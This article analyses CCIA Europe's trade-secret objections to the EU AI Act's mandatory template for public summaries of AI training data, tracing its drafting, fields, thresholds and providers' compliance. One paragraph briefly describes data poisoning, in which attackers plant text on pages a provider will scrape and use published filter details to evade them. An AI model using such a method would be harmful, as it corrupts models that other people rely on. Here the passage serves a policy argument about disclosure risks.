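# CCIA Europe's objections to the EU template for AI training-data summaries

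## The duty to publish a training-data summary, and who argued over it

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Its provider is whoever places it on the EU market. The Act left the summary's level of detail to a template to be written by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In 2025 CCIA Europe, which lobbies in Brussels for large technology companies, argued that too much detail would give away trade secrets. Rightsholders, meaning the authors, publishers, record labels and others who own copyright or a related right, feared that too little detail would leave them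 unable to find out whether anyone had used their work.

### What the Act requires

Article 53 imposes four duties on providers, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and, under paragraph 1(d), "draw up and make publicly available a sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Most providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) interprets this arrangement as deliberate, with sensitive information going to narrow audiences under confidentiality and the public getting a summary.

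The Act protects trade secrets unevenly across these duties. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The duty towards companies that build on the model includes an express reservation for trade secrets. Article 53(7) adds confidentiality rules for whatever the authorities obtain, which protects a file sent to the AI Office but not a document on a public website. Paragraph 1(d), which requires the summary, contains no reservation. The protection for the summary comes from Recital 107, a passage in the Act's preamble. Recitals guide the reading of the articles but do not create duties or exemptions by themselves, so the text that best supports the industry's position is legally weaker than the duty the industry wanted to limit. The statement that the summary should help rightsholders enforce their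 rights has the same weakness, because it also appears only in the recital.

Most of the dispute is about one long sentence of that recital, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reproduces in full. This section discusses the sentence in parts, starting with the phrase it is meant to explain.

The binding article requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", but the Act does not define the term, as the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in early 2025. The recital gives a purpose for the detail, which is to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights". On that reading, even a long summary fails the test if no rightsholder could learn anything usable from it. According to the Commission's notice, the parties with legitimate interests also include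 people whose personal data went into training, consumers, researchers, and companies that want to judge how diverse the data was before they build on a model.

The summary should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Rightsholders can cite the first half of this phrase and providers the second. The summary clearly has to be broad, so a provider cannot describe its public datasets and leave out what it scraped from the web. It is less clear what counts as technical detail. The threshold of a quality filter surely counts, but a newspaper's name surely doesn't, and a list of a million newspaper articles is long without being technical in any ordinary sense. Slaughter and May took the recital to mean that providers need not specify each copyrighted work. CSPLA (2024), the French government's advisory council on literary and artistic property, concluded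 that the text does not exclude a list of the protected content used. The Commission eventually took the narrower view, partly because a list of individual works would go beyond a "summary", which is the word used in the article itself.

The recital then gives the examples of "listing the main data collections or sets", such as large private or public databases, and providing a narrative explanation of other sources. Providers will stress "main" and "narrative", while rightsholders will stress "listing" and the inclusion of private databases. Because these are only examples, they set neither a minimum nor a maximum.

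Finally, the recital calls for taking "due account" of the need to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, which means weighing that need against other interests. *EU Training Data Transparency*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, describes this as due consideration without absolute deference. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*, from the European think tank Open Future, argues that trade secrets cannot be a blanket excuse. CCIA's template started from a stricter rule, that transparency measures "may not compromise" trade secrets. Under that rule, a provider could withhold an item by showing that it is a genuine secret, whereas under the recital the secret must also outweigh an author's interest in finding out what happened to their work.

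The grammar of the sentence slightly favours rightsholders, since the stated aim is to help them enforce their rights and trade secrets come in a subordinate clause. This is a weak argument, and a provider can fairly reply that the clause opens the sentence and qualifies everything after it.

Both camps can also use Recital 108. The European Commission notes that, under this recital, the AI Office supervises the duty without checking work by work what a provider used. Providers can infer that nobody needs work-level information in the summary, while rightsholders can infer that they need it to look for their works themselves, since no official will.

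### The text-and-data-mining exception and the opt-out

Rightsholders care so much about the summary because of an older law, the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Training a model normally involves copying works, and copyright gives the owner control over copying. Article 4 of the directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It lets anyone, including a company acting for profit, copy works for this purpose without permission or payment, provided they have lawful access to them. The exception does not apply where the rightsholder has opted out by reserving their rights under Article 4(3).

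For material on the web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. The most familiar tool is robots.txt, a website file that states which crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) may collect which pages. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a workable compromise but adds that it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when one is valid. CCIA Europe likewise asks for international standards in *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026). It also wants opt-outs settled well before training, because selecting data and training a model often takes 12 months or longer.

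A newspaper that has opted out can't easily tell whether a provider respected that. Its server logs may show visits from a crawler that identified itself, but not whether the pages ended up in a training set. The provider may also have obtained a copy from a dataset that someone else compiled, without its own crawler ever visiting the site. An opt-out posted in 2024 may also be no help against a copy made in 2022. The newspaper therefore needs to know which sites the provider scraped, which datasets it used, which crawlers it ran and when, but the provider holds that information. Article 53(1)(c) obliges providers to identify and honour opt-outs, but without some account of the data, an outsider has little means of checking whether a provider follows its policy. CSPLA's task force called the copyright policy and the summary inseparable for this kind of reason.

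A lack of information about training data can weaken a claim, as a pending case shows. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Budapest over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two of them about training. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court on 3 November that those two questions were inadmissible because they were hypothetical. One of his reasons was that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A published training-data summary might have filled that gap, but only if it listed the publisher's site.

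Szpunar discussed training anyway. He considered that it involves acts of reproduction, and that applying the exception to them would neither conflict with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges agree with him, the opt-out will matter even more, because it will often determine whether copying is lawful.

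### CCIA Europe and its members

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), founded in 1972, describes itself as an international not-for-profit trade association with its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. CCIA Europe is the Brussels operation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, named Amazon, Google and Meta among its members in late November. Stieffatre, in *AI Act*, a June 2025 report for the news service Agence Europe, added Apple and described the members as large, mainly American digital companies. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* page lists representatives of Google, Amazon and Apple, with Amazon's as vice chairman. All four companies develop general-purpose models, so the template applies to them directly.

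CCIA's Washington parent and its Brussels office played somewhat different parts. The voluntary disclosure form of 14 January 2025, the CCIA template, was published in the whole association's name as a "global industry template". The press release that launched it, CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025), quotes a spokesman from each office. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe spoke of safeguarding "valuable trade secrets". Joshua Landau, CCIA's senior counsel for innovation policy, asked that transparency measures be technically reasonable and proportionate, and did not mention trade secrets. Not much should be read into this difference, since the form's first principle covers trade secrets and the members endorsed it. But the Brussels office did most of the arguing with the Commission and over the wording of the AI Act.

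Part of what the members stand to lose is commercial. According to the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides that includes a digest of its first consultation, industry respondents warned that overly detailed disclosure could harm their competitive advantage and create security vulnerabilities. They wanted a broad reading of "trade secrets", and they opposed disclosing specific works or web addresses, particular data-processing methods, and the precise composition of the training set. The concern about composition is credible, because finding a good mixture of sources takes expensive experiments, and a rival who knew the proportions would save much of that cost.

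Disclosure also creates legal exposure, because a newspaper can use the same information to check its opt-out and to sue. In its June 2026 submission, CCIA Europe warned that additional reporting mandates would "compromise trade secrets, and threaten model security". It also opposed a presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a provider had used a work unless the provider showed otherwise. One of its objections was the risk of "excessive litigation". A company can sincerely have both worries, but secrecy about which websites it scraped protects it from plaintiffs as well as competitors, and trade-secret law exists to protect it from competitors. It therefore seems right to ask what a competitor could do with each item in the template.

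CCIA Europe's attitude to the Act as a whole changed. On 26 June 2025, about a month before the Commission published the template, it called on European leaders to pause the Act's implementation. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding report that floated prior authorisation or broad licensing for training, both stricter than the template. The association replied in CCIA's *AI & Copyright* (2026) that the EU should "let the Copyright Directive and AI Act do their job".

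### From consultation to publication

The AI Office opened a consultation on general-purpose AI on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and closed it on 18 September. It received over 430 responses and used them to prepare its first sketch of the template, the January outline, which it presented on 17 January 2025. Three days earlier, CCIA had published its own template, which it said it hoped would inform the official one. The Office's slides summed up its approach to trade secrets as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". That approach depends on the list of ingredients not being a secret itself, which providers who objected to naming web addresses disputed.

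On 17 January, the Office presented the template to a working group on copyright, whose members were taking part in the parallel drafting of a Code of Practice. Each participant could submit up to 500 words of written comments by noon on 31 January. The Office planned to present the template again at the end of February and adopt it in the second quarter of the year, but the Commission did not publish the final version until 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. The Commission says the final text reflects comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, business associations, rightsholders' organisations, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. The Office also discussed the draft with representatives of the member states and a working group of the European Parliament.

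The template and the Code of Practice differ in legal force, though they are easy to confuse because their drafting processes shared people, meetings and deadlines. The Code, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, is voluntary. A provider may sign it and rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 53, for instance with the duty to have a copyright policy, or it may stay out and satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. In its published answers to common questions, however, the European Commission calls use of the template mandatory and describes it as the "sole guidance" for the summary.

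In January 2025 the AI Office still left room for the Code to add voluntary commitments on how detailed a summary should be. If the drafters had added them, a provider that disliked the extra detail could have declined to sign. With the template as the only guidance, every provider on the EU market would have to follow what the Commission wrote into it or risk a fine, and no provider would have to include anything more.

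## CCIA's own template and its trade-secret argument

Every provider would have to use the official template, so the large technology companies had good reason to influence it before the AI Office settled on a draft. CCIA published its own form, *Principles and Template: Transparency in AI Model Training Data*, three days before the January outline, so the form could not have been a reply to the outline. Three days also left very little time to change the presentation, so any influence the form had was probably on the drafting that followed.

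### What companies would disclose

CCIA outlined the form at the launch. A company would list the types of data it used to train a particular model, such as podcasts or books. It would state the main data sources, such as open-access archives, large public datasets or scraped public websites. It would also explain how it selected the data and used it in training.

CCIA's template would do little to help a newspaper that has opted out find out whether a provider copied its articles anyway. A provider could write "news articles" under types and "scraping of public websites" under sources, and the newspaper would learn nothing about its own site. CCIA's launch statement does not mention domain names, crawlers, collection dates or amounts of data. An entry for public datasets could help more if the provider named them, because outsiders can search some of these datasets for a particular site.

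Open Future (2024) published a rival blueprint in September that went much further. Providers would give the total number of works and tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), the number of datasets and their size in gigabytes, and a list of every dataset they had used. On the listing of datasets, CCIA's form is closer to the wording of Recital 107, which gives listing the "main" data collections as an example, but it does less to serve the recital's purpose of helping rightsholders.

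It is slightly surprising that the form includes an explanation of how a company selected its data, since one would expect the selection process to contain trade secrets. Presumably CCIA's members were happy to describe it in general terms. A provider reveals no secrets by writing that it removed duplicates and low-quality pages, but it might if it published the filter it used and the score a page needed to pass.

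The first of the eight principles behind the form limits all these disclosures. It is stricter on trade secrets than the recital, and also broader, since it protects model safety, which the recital does not mention, and expressly covers third parties' secrets as well as the provider's own. CCIA's first principle contains only safeguards, whereas another association, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), asked in a single sentence for the summary to safeguard trade secrets and model safety and to be "sufficiently detailed to be helpful to rightsholders".

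BSA (2025), which represents business-software companies, filed comments on the AI Office's draft on 30 January, a day before the deadline. CCIA had launched its own template before that draft was presented. CCIA Europe appears to have published neither comments on the draft nor a statement on the final EU template, so the best evidence of its views is what it wrote about disclosure before and after those documents came out.

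### The case for less detail

The trade-secret objection predates CCIA's template and did not come only from American companies. In January 2024, before the AI Act was adopted, the French government reportedly objected that the summary would violate the business secrets of developers such as Mistral, a French start-up. Instead of a public document, it wanted a third party to collect rightsholders' requests and take them to the companies. *Transparency is no threat to business secrets* (2024), by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, called this proposal deeply flawed and said it would undermine a key transparency measure. The final Act kept the words "publicly available". Legislators had therefore heard the general objection and still chose publication, which makes it hard to argue that trade secrets should rule out the summary altogether, although how much detail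 to publish was still open to argument.

CCIA's version starts from the claim that a provider's choice of data is a competitive asset. In a 2024 position paper, which Open Future quoted that December, CCIA wrote that trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs" and that the exact content used for training is very sensitive in such a dynamic market. The industry's behaviour gives this some support. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, and Open Future itself attributes the wider decline in transparency to growing competition. Withholding this information suggests that companies consider it valuable, but fear of copyright claims would have led them to do the same, so their secrecy doesn't show how much of the value lies in keeping the information from rivals.

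CCIA also argues that detailed disclosure would endanger the models themselves. When it launched the form, it did not explain how. The most likely danger is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text on pages that a provider will later use for training. An attacker could use a list of scraped sites to choose where to plant the text, and a description of the filters to get it past them. The worry about filters seems stronger, because anyone can guess that providers scrape the biggest sites, and an old list of small sites helps only if the provider scrapes them again. This argument is separate from trade secrecy, because a provider could have a good security reason to withhold information that has no commercial value.

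CCIA offered its form as a "concise and effective" way to report on training data, which fits a law that requires only a summary of the data. Open Future used the word "summary" against CCIA, arguing that the template was never going to require companies to share the exact content they trained on, so CCIA's paper had misrepresented the duty. Open Future is right about the law but a little unfair to CCIA, which was responding to an actual demand from rightsholders, who were asking the AI Office for work-by-work disclosure of all sources.

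The last argument is that the EU should align with international approaches and avoid setting standards alone. Padova and Thess (2024), two lawyers, discussed the voluntary Code of Practice in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper published by CCIA. They argued that providers operate worldwide and already face many overlapping codes and principles, including a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. They also warned that very detailed rules would soon be out of date, an objection that does not depend on trade secrecy. Under Article 56(1) of the Act, which covers such codes, the AI Office must take international approaches into account, but the paragraph that requires the training-data summary contains no such instruction.

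Alignment also might not mean disclosing less. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a state law in force since 1 January 2026 that requires developers to post a public summary of their training datasets. The law requires only a "high-level" summary, which suits CCIA, but it lists 12 categories of information, including the datasets' sources or owners.

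Industry respondents to the European AI Office's 2024 consultation were more specific. According to the Office, they wanted to withhold works, URLs, processing methods, exact composition, algorithms, model architecture and legal advice. The Office did not say which company or association asked for what, so CCIA may not have wanted all of it. Rightsholders would lose little if architecture and legal advice stayed private, since neither is training content. They most need the works and URLs. Composition and processing methods matter less to a newspaper looking for its own articles, and a competitor could probably learn more from them.

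### Would the information qualify as a trade secret?

Article 2(1) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) defines a trade secret as information that is secret, is commercially valuable because it is secret, and has been protected by reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies similar conditions to AI companies and includes their internal information about training data among the things that could qualify.

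Open Future rejects trade secrets as a "blanket excuse" and wants providers to justify each claim by category of information. Information must be unknown to outsiders to be a trade secret, but that alone isn't enough. Data from public websites, or from repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face, arguably isn't secret. Even where the data is secret, a short description of it may not be secret, since nobody can reconstruct a dataset from its summary.

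The argument about public data has a gap, because the summary would disclose that a provider trained on a dataset, which may be secret even when the dataset is public. If a provider used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, its rivals might not know this for certain, so the information could count as secret. But it probably wouldn't have the commercial value that a trade secret needs, since rivals can download the same archive and most will assume that everyone uses it. A provider that used an obscure but unusually useful dataset has a better claim, because the dataset's name alone could save a competitor months of searching.

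The name of a single scraped domain will rarely qualify as a trade secret. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a provider scraped a well-known newspaper, and a provider whose crawler identifies itself to the site has done little to keep its visits secret. Small specialist sites with very good material may be exceptions.

For a licensing deal, it matters whether the summary would reveal only the deal's existence or also its terms. Companies often announce such deals, so their existence is no longer secret, but they usually keep the price, duration and any exclusivity confidential. A rival bidding for the same archive would like to know those terms. An unannounced deal is harder to classify, because its existence could show competitors what kind of data the provider thinks it lacks. CCIA's concern for third parties also makes sense here, because a publisher that sold its archive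 cheaply to one company won't want the next buyer to find out.

The data mix, meaning the proportions in which a provider combines its sources, has the strongest claim to trade-secret protection. Outsiders cannot observe it, and a competitor who learned it could copy it without repeating the experiments used to find it. Open Future doubts that high-level information about composition would be worth much without more context. That seems right for a statement that most of a model's text came from the web, but less so for exact percentages by source.

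If a court judged each item alone, most dataset names and domains would fail the test. The best answer is that a compilation can be secret even when its parts are public. The directive's definition covers information that is not generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A complete list of scraped domains could qualify, much as a customer list can when every customer is in the phone book. Someone had to work out which sites were worth scraping, and a competitor with the list could skip much of that work. It could skip even more if the list also showed how much text came from each site.

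This argument seems correct, and Open Future's analysis doesn't really answer it. But it protects only the provider's combination of sources. A provider has reason to withhold the complete list or the amount of data from each site, but not to refuse to tell a newspaper whether its own site is included, since a single entry reveals almost nothing about the whole. A long but incomplete list is harder to judge. How much a competitor learns from it depends on how much of the full list it includes, whether the provider ranks the entries, and how many of them any competent crawler would have found anyway.

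EU law can require companies to disclose trade secrets, so it does not protect them "at all costs". Article 1(2)(b) of the directive allows EU or national rules that make companies reveal trade secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. Open Future cites this provision, and a recital under which trade secrecy should not undermine fundamental rights or the public interest, to argue that the summary is consistent with trade-secret law.

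The directive leaves disclosure duties in other laws intact without deciding how far they go, so it does not determine how much the Commission should ask for. That depends on the AI Act, which does not define "sufficiently detailed" and calls for due account of trade secrets. A provider could not rely on the directive to leave a validly required field blank. It could still argue that the Act never allowed the Commission to require that field, but the time to make that argument was while the AI Office was drafting the template.

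### Delay, and disclosure elsewhere

By June 2025, CCIA Europe was complaining that the official template did not exist yet. *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025), its response to a Commission consultation, pointed out that the duties would apply in less than two months while the Code of Practice, the guidelines and the template were all missing. It asked the Commission to postpone the Act's timetable and give companies a reasonable period to comply. The complaint about the template was a good one, because a company can't easily prepare a summary without knowing what to put in it. The response does not mention trade secrets. On 10 July, when the Commission published the Code, CCIA Europe again asked for more time and said that companies had been "left in the dark".

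In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to simplify the AI Act, which gave CCIA Europe a chance to ask for changes to the law itself. CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026) requested fixed later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and a 12-month grace period for transparency duties such as marking AI-generated content. It did not request changes to the training-data summary. Perhaps the association's members could accept the final template by then, but the omission is weak evidence of that because the paper mainly responded to the Commission's own proposals, which concerned other duties.

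CCIA has continued to use the trade-secret argument outside Europe. In March 2025 it opposed AB 412, a California disclosure bill, warning that the bill would jeopardise trade secrets and let bad-faith actors use the law for "competitive or legal advantage" (CCIA, 2025). As in Brussels, it was worried about both competitors and plaintiffs.

CCIA's fullest later statement concerns Japan, which issued a draft code on generative AI and intellectual property in December 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow part of it has to explain why. CCIA (2026) objected that Japan was moving towards "EU-style disclosure requirements" and cited its own template as a contribution to international efforts. A year earlier it had urged the EU to align with other countries, but it asked Japan, which was moving closer to the EU, to follow voluntary standards and the OECD's principles instead.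 The alignment it wants seems to be convergence on lighter and more flexible rules.

In its comments on Japan, CCIA also applies the trade-secret claim very broadly, writing that even high-level descriptions of data sourcing and crawler operations may expose sensitive information. Yet its own template has companies describe their main sources and how they selected the data, and later in the same comments it asks Japan to confirm that "high-level, qualitative disclosures are sufficient". These statements are compatible if some high-level descriptions are harmless and others aren't, but then a provider has to say which are which, and why, as Open Future had asked in 2024.

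Under the Japanese draft, people considering legal action could also ask a company for easily confirmable information, such as whether it had used a specific URL. CCIA replied that handling such requests at scale would be a substantial burden, and that source-level attribution is infeasible because models learn statistical relationships and do not store their sources as separate records. The objection about burden is reasonable, but the one about attribution is mostly beside the point. It may well be impossible to tell which article influenced a given sentence of a chatbot's output, but a provider can check whether an article was in the training set by searching its own files, if it kept them, without examining the model. CCIA added that the requests would bring no obvious benefit "beyond facilitating litigation". In the EU, helping rightsholders enforce their rights is one purpose of the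 summary, according to Recital 107 of the AI Act.

CCIA Europe has raised similar worries about information that only officials and a few others would see. In April 2026 it responded to draft rules on how the Commission would evaluate models and conduct proceedings that can end in fines. In that response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), it asked for tighter limits on who may read the case file, which could include source code and "highly sensitive trade secrets". The trade-secret argument is much stronger here than for a list of websites, because a rival with a provider's source code could use it immediately. The association also objected that one independent expert might evaluate several competing providers and leak information from one to another. An intermediary like the one France proposed in 2024 to take rightsholders' questions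 to all the companies would raise the same concern if it held the companies' data.

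## The Commission's template, from the January outline to the final text

The January outline included far more than the three general entries in CCIA's form. The European AI Office (2025) proposed separate fields for each kind of source, nearly all of them requiring figures. By July the Commission had removed most of the required figures but kept the fields.

In the table, "if a main source" means that CCIA announced no separate entry for that kind of data, so a company would mention it only if it was one of its main sources.

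| Item | CCIA template, as outlined at launch | January outline | Final template | Change from January to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | No amounts | Tokens or bytes of text, number of images, minutes of audio and video, in total and for each kind of source | One of three broad ranges per modality, all sources together | Towards industry |
| Public datasets | Main sources, such as large public datasets | Number of datasets; names, links and dates for those above 5% of the category | Names and links for those above 3% of the public data in any modality; general description of the rest | Mostly towards rightsholders |
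| Licensed data | If a main source | Size per modality | Yes or no, plus modality | Towards industry |
| Other private datasets | If a main source | Number and size; description of those above 5% of the category, with names and links if available | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Towards industry |
| Scraped domains | Scraped websites as a source, no domain names | Top 10% for each modality; for small companies, top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower | Top 10% by size of content, across modalities; same rule for small companies | List kept, wording looser |
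| User data | If a main source | Size per modality; list of services | Yes or no, modality, general description of services | Towards industry |
| Synthetic data | If a main source | Size per modality; name of the AI model | Names of models on the market; information about any others | Mixed |
| Opt-out measures | Possibly under data selection | Measures during and after collection; protocols honoured | Measures before and during collection; protocols honoured, including by dataset suppliers | Mixed |
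| Content removal | Possibly under data selection | What the provider considers unwanted; list of measures | General description of measures against illegal content | Towards industry |

The biggest concession to industry concerned the size of the training data. In January the AI Office wanted providers to disclose the amount of data from each kind of source as well as the total, so anyone could have worked out how much of a model's text came from licensed archives, scraped pages or users' conversations. Those shares roughly reveal the data mix, which has the best claim to be a trade secret, and disclosing them is hard to reconcile with the Office's own promise to leave the recipe secret. In the final template, a provider ticks one size range per modality. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The ranges for images are divided at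 1 million and 1 billion, and those for audio and for video at 10,000 and 1 million hours.

These ranges reveal very little. In a July 2026 blog post, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all ticked the top range for text, and so had Hugging Face for a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

The Commission also narrowed the template's field on content removal. In the January outline, the field covered content that a provider considered unwanted, which could have included material removed by its quality filters. The final field covers only illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or the unauthorised use of protected works, and expressly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable. CCIA's own form had companies explain how they selected their data, so on this point the mandatory template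 requires less than the industry had offered.

In the opt-out field, the January outline would have required providers to describe how they found and removed opted-out material after collecting it, for example when a newspaper opted out after a crawler had already visited. The final text drops this requirement. But it adds a requirement to cover the opt-out protocols honoured by third parties that supplied the provider's datasets, which helps publishers whose sites the provider's own crawler never visited.

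The remaining fields caused less argument. A provider gives its name and contact details, any representative in the EU, the model's version, any model it was built on, the date the model went on the market, the latest date of data collection and the languages covered. The provider also describes the types of content in its own words, whereas the January outline had tick boxes for categories such as "News, journalism and opinions". The last field covers any other data, such as digitised books or examples written by contractors.

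### The Commission's reasons

In points 16 to 22 of its notice, the European Commission explains why it asks for more detail about some sources than others. Generally, providers must give specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. The Commission wanted to keep confidential both commercially sensitive information about sources and "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their ...".

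The Commission asks for little detail about licensed data on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. This reasoning works for a publisher that licensed its own archive, but less well for a photographer whose pictures reached the provider through an aggregator. The template treats a deal with a rightsholder's representative the same as a deal with the rightsholder, even though the photographer may never have seen the contract.

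The same reason can't justify the rule for other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, because the rightsholders made no deal. Outsiders probably most need to identify these datasets, yet a provider must name only those already publicly known. The Commission presents this as protection for trade secrets, but it checks only whether the name is secret, not whether the secrecy has any commercial value. A provider that bought a collection of copied e-books from an obscure broker could omit the collection's name and describe it as text that includes copyright-protected material.

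Providers must say more about public datasets because the Commission considers the information in them already public. For scraped data, a provider must name its crawlers and give their purpose, the months of collection and the kinds of site they visited. It must also describe the crawlers' behaviour, for instance whether they respected robots.txt and paywalls. The domain list is the Commission's compromise between providing useful information and protecting trade secrets. Ranking domains by size seems a sensible way to protect those secrets, since the small specialist sites that might give a provider a competitive advantage mostly stay off the list. This disadvantages small rightsholders, who also stay off it. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but does not require it.

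In the template, the Commission asks for "minimal information" about user data and gives no particular reason. It is more careful about synthetic data, which is training material generated by another AI model. Without a rule, a provider could train an internal model on scraped novels, train its public model on the internal model's output, and report only synthetic data. The Commission therefore asks for a general description of the internal model's training data, if known, to the extent that rightsholders may need it or it prevents this kind of evasion.

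Under point 22, providers need not disclose the exact mix. A footnote there reads "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach" but names no case, and appears to be an unfinished drafting note.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, counted after filtering. Text that it scraped itself or licensed doesn't count towards this total. A dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3% of the total, or 300 billion tokens. The provider must name a dataset of 320 billion tokens, and can't avoid this by splitting it in two. It doesn't have to name a dataset of 250 billion tokens unless that dataset also exceeds 3% of the public data in another modality, such as images. If text were the provider's only public data, the 5% threshold in the January outline would have been 500 billion tokens, and the provider wouldn't have had to name either dataset.

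The rule also limits the length of the list, because at most 33 datasets can each hold more than 3% of the total. A provider with hundreds of public text datasets names no more than 33 of them and describes the others in general terms.

Suppose a provider scraped 2 million domains. It would list the top 10%, or 200,000. A small or medium-sized company would list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so in this case 1,000. The 5% limit applies only if the company scraped fewer than 20,000 domains. In January the AI Office had denied this shorter list to small companies whose models pose systemic risks (the most advanced models, which have extra duties under the Act), but the final template has no such exception.

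### How to count the top 10%

Two weeks after the Commission published the template, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, that companies could not tell whether the domain list's 10% applied to each modality separately or to all of them together. They also did not know how to measure the size of a site's content. The January outline had asked for the top 10% for each modality.

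The choice can greatly change which domains are listed. In the invented example, suppose that all 2 million domains contain text and 300,000 of them also contain video. A provider that ranks each modality separately lists the top 200,000 domains for text and the top 30,000 for video, or between 200,000 and 230,000 names once it removes duplicates. A big newspaper would almost certainly be among them. If the provider ranks everything together by file size, video sites could fill all 200,000 places, because a few hours of video can take up as much storage as decades of articles. A newspaper without video might then not appear, however many of its articles the provider took. The final template calls for a list that is "representative" across modalities, which seems to rule out that result, but it gives no formula.

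Whether the provider measures before or after filtering also matters. Under the template, providers count public datasets after filtering, but for domains the template refers to "the size of the content scraped". If a crawler took a million pages from a site and the provider's filters kept a thousand, the site would rank high by the amount scraped but low by the amount used.

Bertuzzi warned that the vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less. The Commission was preparing further guidance at the time, but its published answers to common questions repeat the 10% rule without settling either point.

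### Fines and deadlines

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary for each new model by the day they place it on the EU market. If they train the model further on new data that changes the summary, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025. In these summaries, they may omit information that they cannot recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, but they must state and justify each gap.

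The AI Office could not enforce these requirements until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

These rules do not seem to have changed in 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* described the dispute over delaying parts of the AI Act as concerning high-risk AI systems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gave the same figures for the fines when the AI Office's powers took effect on schedule. The 2027 date for older models still stood in August, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post by AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin.

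### What providers have published

Few providers complied while the AI Office had no power to fine them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively but had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which they published in March 2026, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had published none, although small open-source teams had published theirs.

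The number then rose to 39 in early August and 80 by early December, according to AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have all published at least one summary. Apple is the only CCIA member named earlier that the lab lists neither as having a summary nor as being late. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and don't have one, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That count is preliminary, and some of these models may not need a separate summary if they are versions of a model that already has one.

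The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer, has an A+ for both, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta get C+ or C for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. The comparison is a little unfair to the large companies, because some of the best-graded projects had less to disclose. Maynard noted that the developers of the open models Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 used no crawlers of their own, no commercially licensed data and no user data, so they could leave the most contested fields empty.

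OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a large provider handles those fields. OpenAI ticks the top range for text, images, audio and video. It says its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt. It also discloses that it trained on people's use of products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and on synthetic data from three earlier models, which it names. The template asks for a yes or no on whether the provider has licensed data commercially. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to archives.

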